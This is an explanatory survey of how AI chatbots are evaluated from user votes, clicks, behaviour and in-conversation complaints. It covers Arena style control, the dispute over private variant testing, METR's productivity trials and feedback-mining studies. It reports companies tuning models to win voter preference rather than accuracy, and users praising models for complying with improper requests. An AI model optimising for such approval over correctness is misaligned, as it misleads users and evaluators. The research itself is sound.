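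One defence of the correction is that the adjusted score estimates which answer voters would prefer if both had the same length and layout. A developer who wants satisfied users can reasonably count good layout in a model's favour, but one who wants correct answers should not, because a model can add headings and bold type without improving the content. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, so readers can choose. To find out how much of the preference for length is deserved, researchers would need to show randomly chosen voters the same content at different lengths. Li and colleagues said they hoped to run randomised trials on length and formatting.

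There is good evidence that style can outweigh correctness. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had models write answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity, and found that confident wording led raters to miss factual errors. They also found preliminary signs that training on human feedback makes models disproportionately more assertive. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Asking for separate scores on several criteria, including accuracy, made LLM judges better at assessing accuracy but did not significantly improve crowdworkers' judgements. So adding a question about accuracy may not fix user ratings.

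Evaluators have since corrected for more features. Arena has added a correction for the emotional tone of an answer. It also found that voters favoured the answer on the left in contests that begin partway through a chat, and added a term for that. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, which describes a rival voting site, lists loading time alongside length and formatting. These corrections work only for features that evaluators measure, and none of them accounts for whether a confident statement is true.

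### Choosing the best of many variants

Developers can also raise a score by choosing which model to submit. Arena lets companies test unreleased models under code names. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 variants that Meta tested privately in the run-up to the Llama 4 release. If a company tests many variants and publishes only the best result, chance has probably pushed that score upwards.

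This effect shrinks as the number of votes grows. In close contests, a score based on 3,000 votes has a typical error of about six points, so the best of 50 identical variants would, on average, score about 14 points too high. Arena puts the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. With 1,000 votes each, the minimum under Arena's current policy, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 22 points too high, which is more than the gap between first and fourth place in November 2026.

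Singh and colleagues simulated much larger gains, but their figures conflict. Their paper reports about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objects that the researchers chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports a live test of two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replies that the margins of error, about 20 points on each score, overlap. The difference is consistent with chance, but a company exploits such chance differences when it submits many variants and keeps the best.

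Arena also argues, correctly, that a lead gained by luck soon disappears because visitors keep voting after a model's release. But new votes do not remove a lead that comes from style. Arena says that any lasting gain must come from a substantially better model, which is true only if votes measure quality. A company with 27 variants that differ in warmth, length and confidence could find the one voters like best without finding the most accurate one.

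The model that people vote on can differ from the one released to the public. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta first entered on Arena's leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", according to an Arena statement quoted by Willison (2025). Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and added the public version to the site.

Access to Arena's data may help companies in a similar way. Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on Arena-Hard, a test built from the same kind of questions, but brought limited benefits on other tasks. Arena points out that Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge instead of human voters, so the experiment does not show how much a model would gain on the public leaderboard.

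The two sides also disagree about whether private testing was an "unstated policy", as Singh and colleagues called it. LMSYS (2024), the group then running the site, published rules in March 2024 that allowed anonymous tests of unreleased models. But in its reply, Arena promised to "explicitly state" that companies may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier rules had not been explicit about it.

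Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which had submitted its own models to the site. Arena sells evaluation services, and Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that annualised revenue from them had reached $100 million by June 2026.

Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows companies to test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a variant before its release. If a company releases a model it tested anonymously, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A company that offers early public access through Arena must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

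Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private score and to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time. The current policy does neither. Labelling scores as preliminary addresses the problem of luck, but companies can still select variants for their appeal to voters.

### Judging one's own results

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested whether people judge more accurately when they experience the result themselves, for instance when a tool saves them time. They ran the study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in software projects where they had worked for five years on average. The researchers randomly chose which tasks allowed AI tools.

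Before the study, the programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. They probably misjudged the effect because they saw how long a task took with AI but not how long it would have taken without it. Users who rate an answer as helpful often don't have that comparison either.

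The slowdown is weak evidence about current tools. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. AI cut working time by an estimated 18% for the returning programmers (with a range from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and 4% for the new ones (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase).

METR considers these figures unreliable because of selection. Some programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. A drop in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger than the estimates, because the missing programmers and tasks were likely the ones for which AI saved the most time.

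It is unclear whether users still overestimate the benefit by as much. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. Their median self-reported speed-up was three times, and their median estimates of the gain in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public results from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

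## Clicks, copying, reading time and other behaviour

The programmers in METR's first trial believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down, which suggests observing what users do instead of asking them. Behavioural data is also far more plentiful than ratings, since almost every user produces some. Search engines have learned from this kind of data since the early 2000s, and much of what is known about how it can mislead comes from search.

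### What a click on a search result means

The developers of a search engine want to know which results are relevant to a query. Simply counting clicks is unfair to results low on the page, because many users never look that far down. The examination model therefore splits the chance of a click into two parts:

P(click at position *k*) = P(seen at *k*) × P(relevant)

Suppose 27% of users click on the top result, and 90% of users look at that position. Only 12% click on a result further down, but only 20% look there. Dividing clicks by views gives a relevance of 27/90 = 30% for the top result and 12/20 = 60% for the lower one. The result with fewer than half the clicks is twice as likely to be relevant. (This is inverse propensity weighting again, with clicks in place of thumbs-ups.)

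The click log does not record how many users looked at each result. A click rate of 12% could come from a relevance of 60% and a 20% chance of being seen, or the other way round. One way to estimate how often users look at each position is to shuffle the results for some users. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation* (2018) explains that shuffling makes the average relevance the same at every position, so any difference in click rates must come from how often users look. However, those users get a badly ordered page.

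*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) uses a less disruptive experiment that swaps the top result with one from a randomly chosen position. If the top result in the example has its click rate fall from 27% to 6% when it moves to the lower position, users look there 6/27 = 22% as often as at the top, which matches the ratio of 20 to 90. This ratio is enough to show that the result that started lower is twice as relevant, although the swap doesn't reveal the 90% and the 20% themselves.

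They ran such swaps for seven days on a live search engine for scientific articles. Among the top 21 positions, the least visible had about 12% of the top position's chance of being seen. They used these visibility estimates to weight three weeks of clicks and trained a new ranking program on the weighted clicks. The new program beat the hand-tuned one the site had been using. In simulations, a program trained on unweighted clicks hardly improved as the number of clicks grew, because its error was mostly bias. With few clicks, however, it did better than the weighted version, whose estimates were noisier.

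Developers may not need the swaps. Most search engines have used more than one ranking program, so their logs already contain cases where the same result appeared at different positions. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) shows how to estimate position bias from these cases.

### What the model leaves out

A search result's position can affect whether users click on it even when they have seen it. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (2007), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked students' eyes while they used Google to answer ten questions. The students looked at the top two results almost equally often but clicked on the top one far more often.

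To find out whether the top result deserved this, the researchers secretly swapped the top two results for some students. When judges considered the top result more relevant, these students clicked only on it 15 times and only on the second result once. When judges considered the second result more relevant, they clicked only on the top result 10 times and only on the second 7 times. These numbers are small, but students who saw Google's normal order behaved similarly. The students apparently trusted the search engine to put the best result first.

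Clicks also depend on the alternatives. When the researchers reversed Google's results, so that the best ones were usually at the bottom, the results students clicked on were less relevant than usual. Clicks are therefore more reliable for comparing a result with its neighbours than for judging whether it is good. For instance, if a user skips the second result and clicks on the third, the third is probably better. Preferences inferred this way matched the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time, not far below the 89.5% agreement between judges. But because this rule always favours a lower result over a higher one, it can't provide evidence that the order on the page is right.

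Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, altered the rankings of a major search engine and tested several explanations for the effect of position. For the top few results, the best explanation was a "cascade", in which users read from the top and leave as soon as they find something worthwhile. If the top result satisfies 30% of users, 70% go on to the second. Replacing the top result with one that satisfies 60% would leave only 40% to go on, so the second result would lose clicks even though it had not changed.

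### Interleaving

Developers can compare two ranking programs by interleaving, which combines their rankings into a single list. In a common version, each round adds the highest-ranked remaining result from each program, in an order decided by a coin toss. The developer credits each click to the program that contributed the result. Both programs have the same chance of getting the good positions, so the advantage of those positions cancels out on average, and developers don't need to estimate which results each user saw.

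Interleaving also reduces noise, because each user compares both programs on the same query. In an A/B test, one group of users may happen to click more or ask easier questions. *Comparing the Sensitivity of Information Retrieval Metrics* (Radlinski and Craswell, 2010) cites evidence that interleaving detects large differences between search engines much more reliably than other click-based methods. *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* reports ten experiments on product searches in which interleaving was 60 times as sensitive as A/B tests. The interleaving results also correlated highly with the A/B results.

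### Why this works poorly for chatbots

A chatbot usually gives one answer, so users cannot skip one result for another, and researchers cannot swap the positions of results. Interleaving sentences from two models would make the answer incoherent. Users can compare two complete answers shown side by side, but they then have to read both, and asking which they prefer collects votes instead of observing behaviour. Chatbots also give users few links to click. Chang and colleagues point out that many chatbots have almost no click data, and that it is unclear how to interpret the clicks that do occur. A user may open a cited page out of interest or because the answer looks wrong.

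The biggest difference between chatbots and search engines is that a good chatbot answer often ends the session. Satisfied search users typically click on a result before leaving, and the log records the click. If a chatbot user closes the page after an answer, they may be satisfied or may have given up.

The examination model still has a rough counterpart in chat. If users object only to real faults, and always object when they notice one, then:

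P(objection) = P(fault) × P(user notices the fault)

Suppose 10% of one model's answers contain a fault and users notice half of these faults, so they object to 5% of its answers. Another model has faults in 20% of its answers, but its fluent style makes them harder to spot. Users notice only a fifth of them and object to 4% of its answers, so the model with twice as many faulty answers appears slightly better. A search engine can measure visibility by moving results around, but a researcher measuring how often users notice faults has to know where the faults are, for example by planting them in an experiment.

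### The same act for opposite reasons

Without a model like the one for search, developers often fall back on simple assumptions, such as treating copying as approval and regenerating as disapproval. Each of the usual signals has at least one good and one bad explanation:

| Behaviour | A good cause | A bad cause |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the answer | The user pastes it into an email and sends it | The user pastes it into a search engine to check a doubtful claim |
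| Regenerating (requesting another answer to the same message) | The user likes a slogan and wants more to choose from | The answer was wrong or missed the point |
| Editing the answer | The draft is worth polishing | The user has to correct its mistakes |
| Spending a long time on it | The user is studying a useful explanation | The user is struggling with a confusing one |
| Continuing the conversation | A good answer has raised a new question | The user has to repeat a request that the model misunderstood |
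| Returning another day | The advice worked, and the user has a new task | The advice failed, and the problem is back |

A user's next action can help to separate the causes. If a user regenerates an answer and then copies the new version, the log contains a comparison, much as it would if someone skipped the second search result and clicked the third. An edit also leaves two versions to compare. Changing "Dear Sir" to "Hi Tom" is a matter of taste, but changing a date probably corrects an error or reflects a fact the user never gave the model. A user who copies only one line of a long answer may have found the rest useless, or may have needed only that line.

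Reading time has long been studied, with mixed results. Joachims, Granka and colleagues cite earlier studies in which it reflected people's interest in news stories. They also cite a study of search in which it did not indicate relevance, because it varied so much between people and tasks. Reading time also depends on length, so users will spend longer on padded answers even if nobody values the padding.

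Return visits seem closest to a measure of lasting value, but they take weeks to collect and depend on habit, price and whether an employer has paid for a rival product. Training a model to increase them is risky because it can reward the model for making its users dependent.

An A/B test can show that a new version causes more copying or longer reading, but not why. If the new version also moves the copy button somewhere more prominent, the increase in copying may be due to the button rather than the answers.

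### Interpreting behaviour in context

A language model can try to work out which cause applies by reading the text around each action. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on AI overviews, the generated summaries that search engines place above ordinary results. Some of the old signals are ambiguous on these pages, which fall between search and chat. Search developers have usually treated more than 30 seconds on a linked page as a sign that it was useful. When the link is below an AI overview, a visit that long may mean that the overview left the question unanswered or made the user curious to learn more.

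The researchers used two datasets. One contained 6,589 searches by about 5,400 users of a commercial search engine, who had rated the overview from one to five in a pop-up questionnaire. The other came from a laboratory study in which 31 participants made 554 searches and rated the overview after each one. The logs recorded how long users viewed the overview and the ordinary results, which results they clicked on, and what they searched for next. The logs contained about four such signals per search.

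For each search, a language model received the query, the overview, the signals and the text of any results involved. It wrote an interpretation of each signal, marked it as positive, negative or neutral, and then predicted the user's rating. For the commercial data, the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 80% of the searches. They rewarded it for predicting ratings close to the user's and for interpreting important signals in agreement with a larger model.

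One user searched for "Conference poster layout", viewed the overview for 42.6 seconds and then searched for "Two-column poster, color scheme". A version of the model trained without the reward for interpretations interpreted the long view as a sign that the overview was comprehensive, and the new search as a sign that it was not what the user wanted. The fully trained version's interpretation was that the overview was too long but that the user had adopted its layout advice. The user had ticked "Too Verbose" and left "Not What I Wanted" unticked. Across the test searches, the fully trained version identified at least one of the user's stated reasons in 50% of cases, compared with 40% for the version trained without the reward for interpretations.

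Its predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with users' ratings on the commercial test data, which accounts for about 21% of the variation in ratings. The average prediction was off by 1.08 points on the five-point scale. Simple rules had lower correlations, 0.29 for one based on viewing and reading times and 0.18 for one based on clicks and new searches. The laboratory data were too few for training, but an untrained model using the same procedure reached 0.41 on them.

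How much of this came from behaviour? The clearest comparison uses the same untrained model with and without the behavioural signals:

| Data | Correlation with behaviour | Correlation without behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial search engine | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Laboratory study | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Behaviour added useful information, but much of the predictive power came from the query and the overview. The predictions are too inaccurate to show whether a particular user was satisfied. Averages over thousands of searches would be much less noisy, and could help developers compare two versions of an overview if the errors affect both equally. Developers would need actual ratings of both versions to check whether they do. The commercial ratings came only from users who answered the pop-up, and users who ignored it may behave differently.

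### Mouse movements and gaze

Chang and colleagues looked for signals in the way people read a chatbot's answers. Their June 2026 dataset covers 1,336 tasks by 59 crowdworkers, who chose topics from a list of Wikipedia titles. For each topic, the worker asked at least three questions and spent at least 90 seconds on the conversation. In 695 tasks, the worker saw answers from two models side by side and said which was better before asking the next question.

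The website recorded the position of the mouse and an estimate of where the worker was looking about every tenth of a second. It tracked gaze through an ordinary webcam, which each worker first calibrated. The researchers turned these records into features such as the time spent on each answer and the furthest point reached in it. They trained a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict which answer the worker preferred.

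| Information used to predict the preference | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text of the question and answers only | about 55% |
| Text lengths, mouse and gaze, all features | 61% |
| Text lengths, mouse and gaze, best 50 features | 64% |
| Best 50 features, without gaze | 63% |
| Best 50 features, without mouse | 61% |

Guessing would be right about half the time, so the rise from 55% to 64% is a clear improvement, but more than a third of the predictions are still wrong. The 64% is probably too high, because the researchers chose the best 50 features using all the data, including the comparisons on which they later tested the predictions. The 61% for all features avoids this problem. With 695 comparisons, each accuracy figure has a sampling error of about two percentage points.

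Mouse data were more useful than webcam data, and websites can already record mouse movements. People have to scroll through a long answer, so their mouse movements follow their reading. With short answers, mouse and eye movements were only weakly related, and the program relied more on gaze. Workers tended to spend more time on the answer they preferred and to read further into it.

These programs predicted the worker's own preference, not whether the answer was correct. The researchers chose topics that people would have heard of but not know well, and models that usually make no errors obvious to such readers. If a worker lingered over a fluent but false paragraph and preferred it, a program that predicted this preference counted as accurate.

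The researchers also used the predictions to train eight small language models, and had GPT-4.1 mini score the results on a ten-point scale. Training on predictions from text alone raised the average score by 0.12 points. Predictions that used the mouse but not gaze raised it by 0.35, but adding gaze reduced the gain to 0.19, even though it made the predictions slightly more accurate. Training on the workers' actual preferences raised the score by only 0.11. Imitations of a preference are unlikely to be better evidence than the preference itself, and Chang and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in the training method, which could give more weight to confident predictions but had no measure of confidence for the workers' own choices. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that mouse movements can replace ratings.

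The setting also differed from ordinary use. Workers could not leave after ten seconds, so the study provides no evidence about early exits, the most ambiguous signal in chat. Only 27 people completed 80% of the tasks.

### Accepting an answer that breaks the rules

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an experiment from November 2026, planted known faults in responses, so participants' behaviour can be compared with answer quality. Each of the 180 online participants had three everyday decisions to make, such as choosing earbuds, a flat or a restaurant for a group, and each decision had three stated requirements. Of the 540 responses they received, 360 broke one of these requirements.

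For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences, and the response followed their answers. In one scenario, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether they wanted to install it themselves, then recommended a lock they could install themselves but that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could discover the missed deadline by comparing the response with the list of requirements next to it.

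| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Sound responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| All responses accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Average time reviewing a response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Responses followed by a written request | 54% | 40% |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

Acceptance was weak evidence of quality. Participants in both groups accepted sound responses more often than faulty ones, but 56% of the accepted responses were faulty in the group without questions and 58% in the group with them, compared with two-thirds of all responses. If only 10% of responses were faulty, as might happen in a better product, and participants accepted sound and faulty responses at the same rates as before, about 7% of the accepted responses would be faulty.

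Review time did not reveal the faults either. In the group with questions, participants spent about as long on faulty responses as on sound ones (p = 0.94). In the other group, the averages work out to roughly 83 seconds for faulty responses and 76 for sound ones. Individual times varied too widely for a gap of this size to help identify a faulty response.

If a company had run this experiment as an A/B test of a new feature, it would have found that users of the version with questions accepted more responses, needed less time, asked for fewer changes and were more satisfied. Some of this improvement was real, because the responses fitted users' preferences better. The share of responses that led participants to request a different option for reasons of taste fell from 19% to 11%. But exactly the same share of responses was faulty in both versions, and the company's measures would not have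 shown that users had also become more likely to accept a response that broke a requirement.

The questions may have given users a false sense that the assistant had dealt with a topic. Participants who received questions accepted 60% of faulty responses when the fault concerned something the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it concerned something else. Zheng and colleagues could not tell whether the difference came from participants answering a question or from seeing their preferences reflected in the text.

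When participants accepted a fault, it seems to have been mostly because they had not noticed it. At the end of the study, the researchers explained each fault and asked participants whether they had spotted it. Participants who said they had noticed the specific problem had left the faulty paragraph unchanged in 24% of cases, compared with 90% for those who said they had suspected some problem and 92% for those who said they had noticed nothing. These answers rely on memory, and people may not like to admit that they missed something.

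Overall, participants reported noticing the fault in 50% of faulty responses without questions and 40% with them, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.075). These percentages are estimates of the missing term in the chat version of the examination model, but only for faults of this kind. In a pilot study with 21 people, six identified a broken requirement, but only one identified a factual error that contradicted the sources. Participants also did not have to live with the results, and people spending their own money might check more carefully.

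### Accepted code and finished software

Programmers using a coding assistant have to accept or reject each suggestion, and the acceptance rate is the share of suggestions shown that they accept. Programmers know their subject and usually have a reason to care whether the code works, so their acceptances should be more informative than the behaviour of casual chatbot users. However, a programmer may accept a suggestion as a starting point and rewrite most of it, or accept it and find a bug a month later.

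The rate also depends on which suggestions the assistant chooses to show. Consider two assistants over a day's work:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 100 | 40 |
| Suggestions accepted | 30 | 20 |
| Acceptance rate | 30% | 50% |
| Accepted suggestions still in use after a month | 24 | 18 |

B has the higher acceptance rate because it offers only short, obvious completions. Its accepted suggestions are also more likely to survive (90% against 80%). But A has contributed more code that lasts, and probably more difficult code. However, A's users had to read and reject 70 suggestions, compared with 20 for B's users, and counting only surviving code would miss that extra work.

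Code survival is also an imperfect measure, because code can stay in place with an undiscovered security flaw or be removed only because a customer's requirements changed. Developers can also track whether the code passes tests, gets a colleague's approval, or later has to be reversed. These outcomes take longer to observe than a click and depend on more than the assistant. But together they let a developer check whether acceptance predicts anything of value, which is rarely possible in ordinary chat.

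Acceptance is harder to interpret when the change is large. A programmer can judge a one-line completion at a glance, but may accept a change that spans twenty files without reading much of the code. The experiment with clarifying questions suggests that such an acceptance is poor evidence about faults nobody noticed.

Counting the code programmers write can mislead in a similar way. Suppose an assistant doubles the amount of code a company's programmers write, but the company makes only 20% more releases. Each release then involves about 1.7 times as much new code as before. The company would report a gain five times as large if it counted code instead of releases.

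Some of the extra code might still make each release better. Testing, review and decisions about what to build can also hold up a release, however fast the code is written.

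## Complaints and corrections written in the conversation

Users who reject an answer often explain why in their next message, whereas click logs can record the rejection but seldom the reason. For example, a user who replies "The museum is closed on Mondays" to a travel plan has reported a specific fault without being asked for a rating.

Developers have to find such messages among ordinary questions and requests before they can use them. The simplest method is to search for words that suggest a complaint. *PersonaForge* (2026) counts a conversation as containing a correction if any message after the first includes an expression such as "wrong", "try again", "fix" or "not what I meant". This takes little computation and gives the same result every time, but it would wrongly count "now fix the bug in my other file" as a correction and miss "I asked for three examples".

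Other researchers give the conversation to a language model and ask it to pick out and classify the feedback. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) collected more than 170,000 pieces of feedback in this way. Later studies adopted its five categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Praise | "Great, thanks" |
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "By house, I mean apartments" |
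| Pointing out an error and correcting it | "No, I said Tuesday, not Thursday" |
| Pointing out an error without correcting it | "That is incorrect" |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure?" |

The boundary between feedback and new requests is unclear. Liu and colleagues treat a request to label the y-axis of a chart as feedback, because it implies that the first chart fell short. But the user could also have thought of the label only after seeing the chart.

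### Recognising feedback

Liu and colleagues studied two public collections of conversations, one from Arena and the other, WildChat, from a service that gave people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their conversations. They read 109 conversations and labelled every user message after the first. Two of them labelled about half of the conversations independently. Their agreement was substantial, with a kappa of 0.70 for whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 for telling praise, complaints and other messages apart, and 0.60 for the full set of categories. However, both labellers had worked on the study itself.

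GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, did much worse on the same conversations. Out of every 100 messages, about 67 contained feedback. The model flagged 39 messages, and 24 of them contained feedback. Its precision was therefore 61% (24 of the 39 it flagged), and its recall was 36% (24 of the 67 with feedback). If it had picked 39 messages at random, about 26 would have contained feedback.

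These figures may be unreliable. The study reports that the model was right 42% of the time when detecting feedback, but 55% of the time when it also had to tell praise from complaints. Merging praise and complaints into one category can't lower accuracy, so the two scores can't come from the same predictions.

Newer models seem to do better, though researchers have tested them less thoroughly. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a larger open model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. It labelled 17% as negative, 1% as positive and 82% as neutral. The researchers checked 200 messages by hand and found most of the positive and negative labels were right.

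The two studies report very different rates of feedback, even though both used WildChat. Liu and colleagues found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages they read, partly because they counted implied dissatisfaction as well as open complaints. A developer can therefore compare two models' complaint rates only if both were measured with the same detector and definition.

### Undeserved praise and unfair complaints

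Praise is rare, and users sometimes give it for behaviour that developers don't want. Liu and colleagues used an automatic tool to score the toxicity of users' prompts. In both collections, prompts whose answers earned praise were slightly more toxic on average than randomly chosen ones. The researchers read the conversations and found that users tended to praise a model for complying with improper requests. Some Arena users also seemed to use praise to coax a model into a harmful task. Training a model to repeat whatever earned praise could therefore weaken its safeguards.

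Users also complain when a model rightly refuses a request. Peng and colleagues turned WildChat messages into 186,000 labelled examples for training a reward model. They used a language model to find complaints about justified refusals, and corrected 572 labels, or 0.3% of the total. When they trained a small reward model without this step, the share of test cases in which it preferred a justified refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. Its score for preferring helpful answers when requests were harmless rose from 72.0% to 97.0%. The 572 labels probably had such a large effect because refusals are rare. Liu and colleagues found them in fewer than 1% of WildChat answers, so the reward model had few other examples of refusals to learn from.

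*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a more general way to deal with unfair feedback. A language model gives each user message two separate labels, one for the user's opinion and one for whether that opinion is reasonable. In one of the paper's examples, a user berates a coding assistant for failing to read a file that another program had locked. The message is negative and unreasonable, so developers can give it less weight or discard it. Another user writes "Looks fine" about a function that never stops running, which is positive but unreasonable, and the instructions forbid using that message as an example of good work.

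The team applied this scheme to 125,528 conversations between the company's senior software engineers and a coding assistant. Of the messages after the opening requests, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive. The model classified only about 0.8% of the complaints as unfair. These roughly 650 complaints slightly outnumber the labels that had a large effect in Peng and colleagues' experiment.

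The 0.8% figure is probably not a good guide to complaints from the general public, because senior engineers know their subject and can run the code. The model that judged fairness saw only the conversation, with the assistant's actions summarized, so it often had little basis for disputing an engineer's claim that the code was broken.

### Whether complaints lead to better answers

Researchers disagree about whether a complaint that names a fault helps a model write a better answer. Liu and colleagues took questions whose answers had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o-mini answer each one twice, once from the question alone and once with the original answer and the complaint as well. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 new answers of each type. GPT-4 scored the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, and on WildBench, which has longer and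 harder ones.

| Source of conversations, model trained | MT-Bench, question only | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, question only | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Arena, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints in training raised three of the four MT-Bench scores but lowered all four WildBench scores. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models learned to guess what users wanted but hadn't said, which makes responses worse when a request is already detailed and clear.

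They also had a reward model compare the two types of answer. It preferred the answer written with the complaint in only 19% of Arena cases and 9% of WildChat cases, rising to 48% and 44% when it was also given the complaint. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the complaint, because the answers written with it were also revisions of a poor draft by an older model, while the others were fresh attempts.

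Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, avoided this problem by starting both versions from the same draft. They took 1,000 complaints from real conversations and had two models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B, revise the criticised answers with and without the complaint. An LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then assessed whether each revision had resolved the complaint. In a separate test, the same judge compared the two revisions without being given the complaint.

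| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints resolved without seeing them | 70% | 26% |
| Complaints resolved after seeing them | 89% | 53% |
| Judge preferred the revision made with the complaint, all cases | 33% | 35% |
| Judge preferred it when only that revision resolved the complaint | 34% | 54% |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that complaints are a strong signal and that LLM judges are biased against the improvements complaints bring. On this view, earlier researchers found little benefit because they relied on these judges.

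The results from real conversations call for caution. The judge scored "resolved" against the complaint itself, so the model that had seen the complaint had the judge's criterion in its input. If a user wrongly insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a revision that agrees could count as a success. The judge was also told to look for new errors, which should have caught some of these cases.

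Agreement between the judge's "resolved" verdicts and a human annotator's was also low, with a kappa of 0.24 on 63 real cases. The two could still have agreed on most cases. If each accepted 80% of revisions, for example, that kappa would mean they agreed on about 76% of them. Random errors by the judge would make the gap between 70% and 89% look smaller than it is, but a bias towards revisions that echo the complaint would make it look larger.

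These errors also affect the last row of the table. Some cases in which only one revision supposedly resolved the complaint must be misclassified, so the judge was not always wrong to prefer the other revision. The judge also could not see the complaint in this test, so it had no information about wishes that the user expressed only afterwards. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried to remove such wishes by keeping only complaints that would apply to anyone asking the same question. A language model judged that 47.9% of complaints met this criterion, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of its decisions.

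Deliberately inserted errors give cleaner evidence. In one test, a model was told to add an error to answers by o3, a strong OpenAI model, such as by reversing cause and effect or deleting a crucial detail. On these answers, the kappa between the judge and human annotators was 0.81. The larger model's success rate rose from 86% to 96% when it saw a simulated complaint explaining the error. It rose by only about three points when the complaint was just that something was wrong.

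In 205 of these cases, the larger model fixed the error only when it saw the complaint. The judge preferred the corrected answer in just 55% of them, even though the other answer still contained the planted error. The revisions made without the complaint had more changes to style, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that these changes misled the judge.

But the paper's title overstates the result, because the judge could usually detect the planted error when the answers differed in little else. When it compared the original answers with the corrupted versions, it chose the original in 97% to 99% of cases. Even if all its failures had been among the 205 difficult cases, it would have been right in more than three-quarters of them.

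Many of the two studies' claims are compatible. A complaint can help a model fix the fault the user had in mind, while training on answers rewritten to satisfy complaints makes a model worse at other tasks. Feedback can also be both useful and noisy, since Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimate that about half of it does not apply to other users. But they have not shown that faulty judging explains Liu and colleagues' poor results, because they did not train any models, and a judge with a general bias against the effects of feedback should have lowered the MT-Bench scores too.

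The Qwen Team's experiments used automatic tests instead of LLM judges to decide whether a model had repaired a piece of software. The team trained one model to imitate all of the coding assistant's responses and another to avoid those that had drawn complaints. The second model solved 59.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, compared with 54.2% for the first. This is good evidence that complaints can improve a model, at least when they come from experts. But the method used only the fact that an engineer had complained, so the result doesn't show whether the content of complaints helps.

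### Which answers users question

The number of complaints also depends on the task and on how an answer is written. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 489,283 answers and the messages that followed them in WildChat and a collection of publicly shared conversations. They distinguished checking an answer ("What is your source?") from challenging it ("The notice says Monday"). Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the 368,644 messages that responded to a checkable claim or recommendation. In the rest, they continued without visible doubt.

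Users questioned answers more often when the answers suggested verifying something or contained a web address. When an answer suggested verification, the ratios of checks to acceptances and of challenges to acceptances were both more than 20% higher than for other answers. When it contained a web address, they were 73% and 86% higher, respectively. These are associations in observational data, and answers on disputed subjects may contain more links. Still, if users question a model's answers more often after a developer adds sources, the answers have not necessarily become worse.

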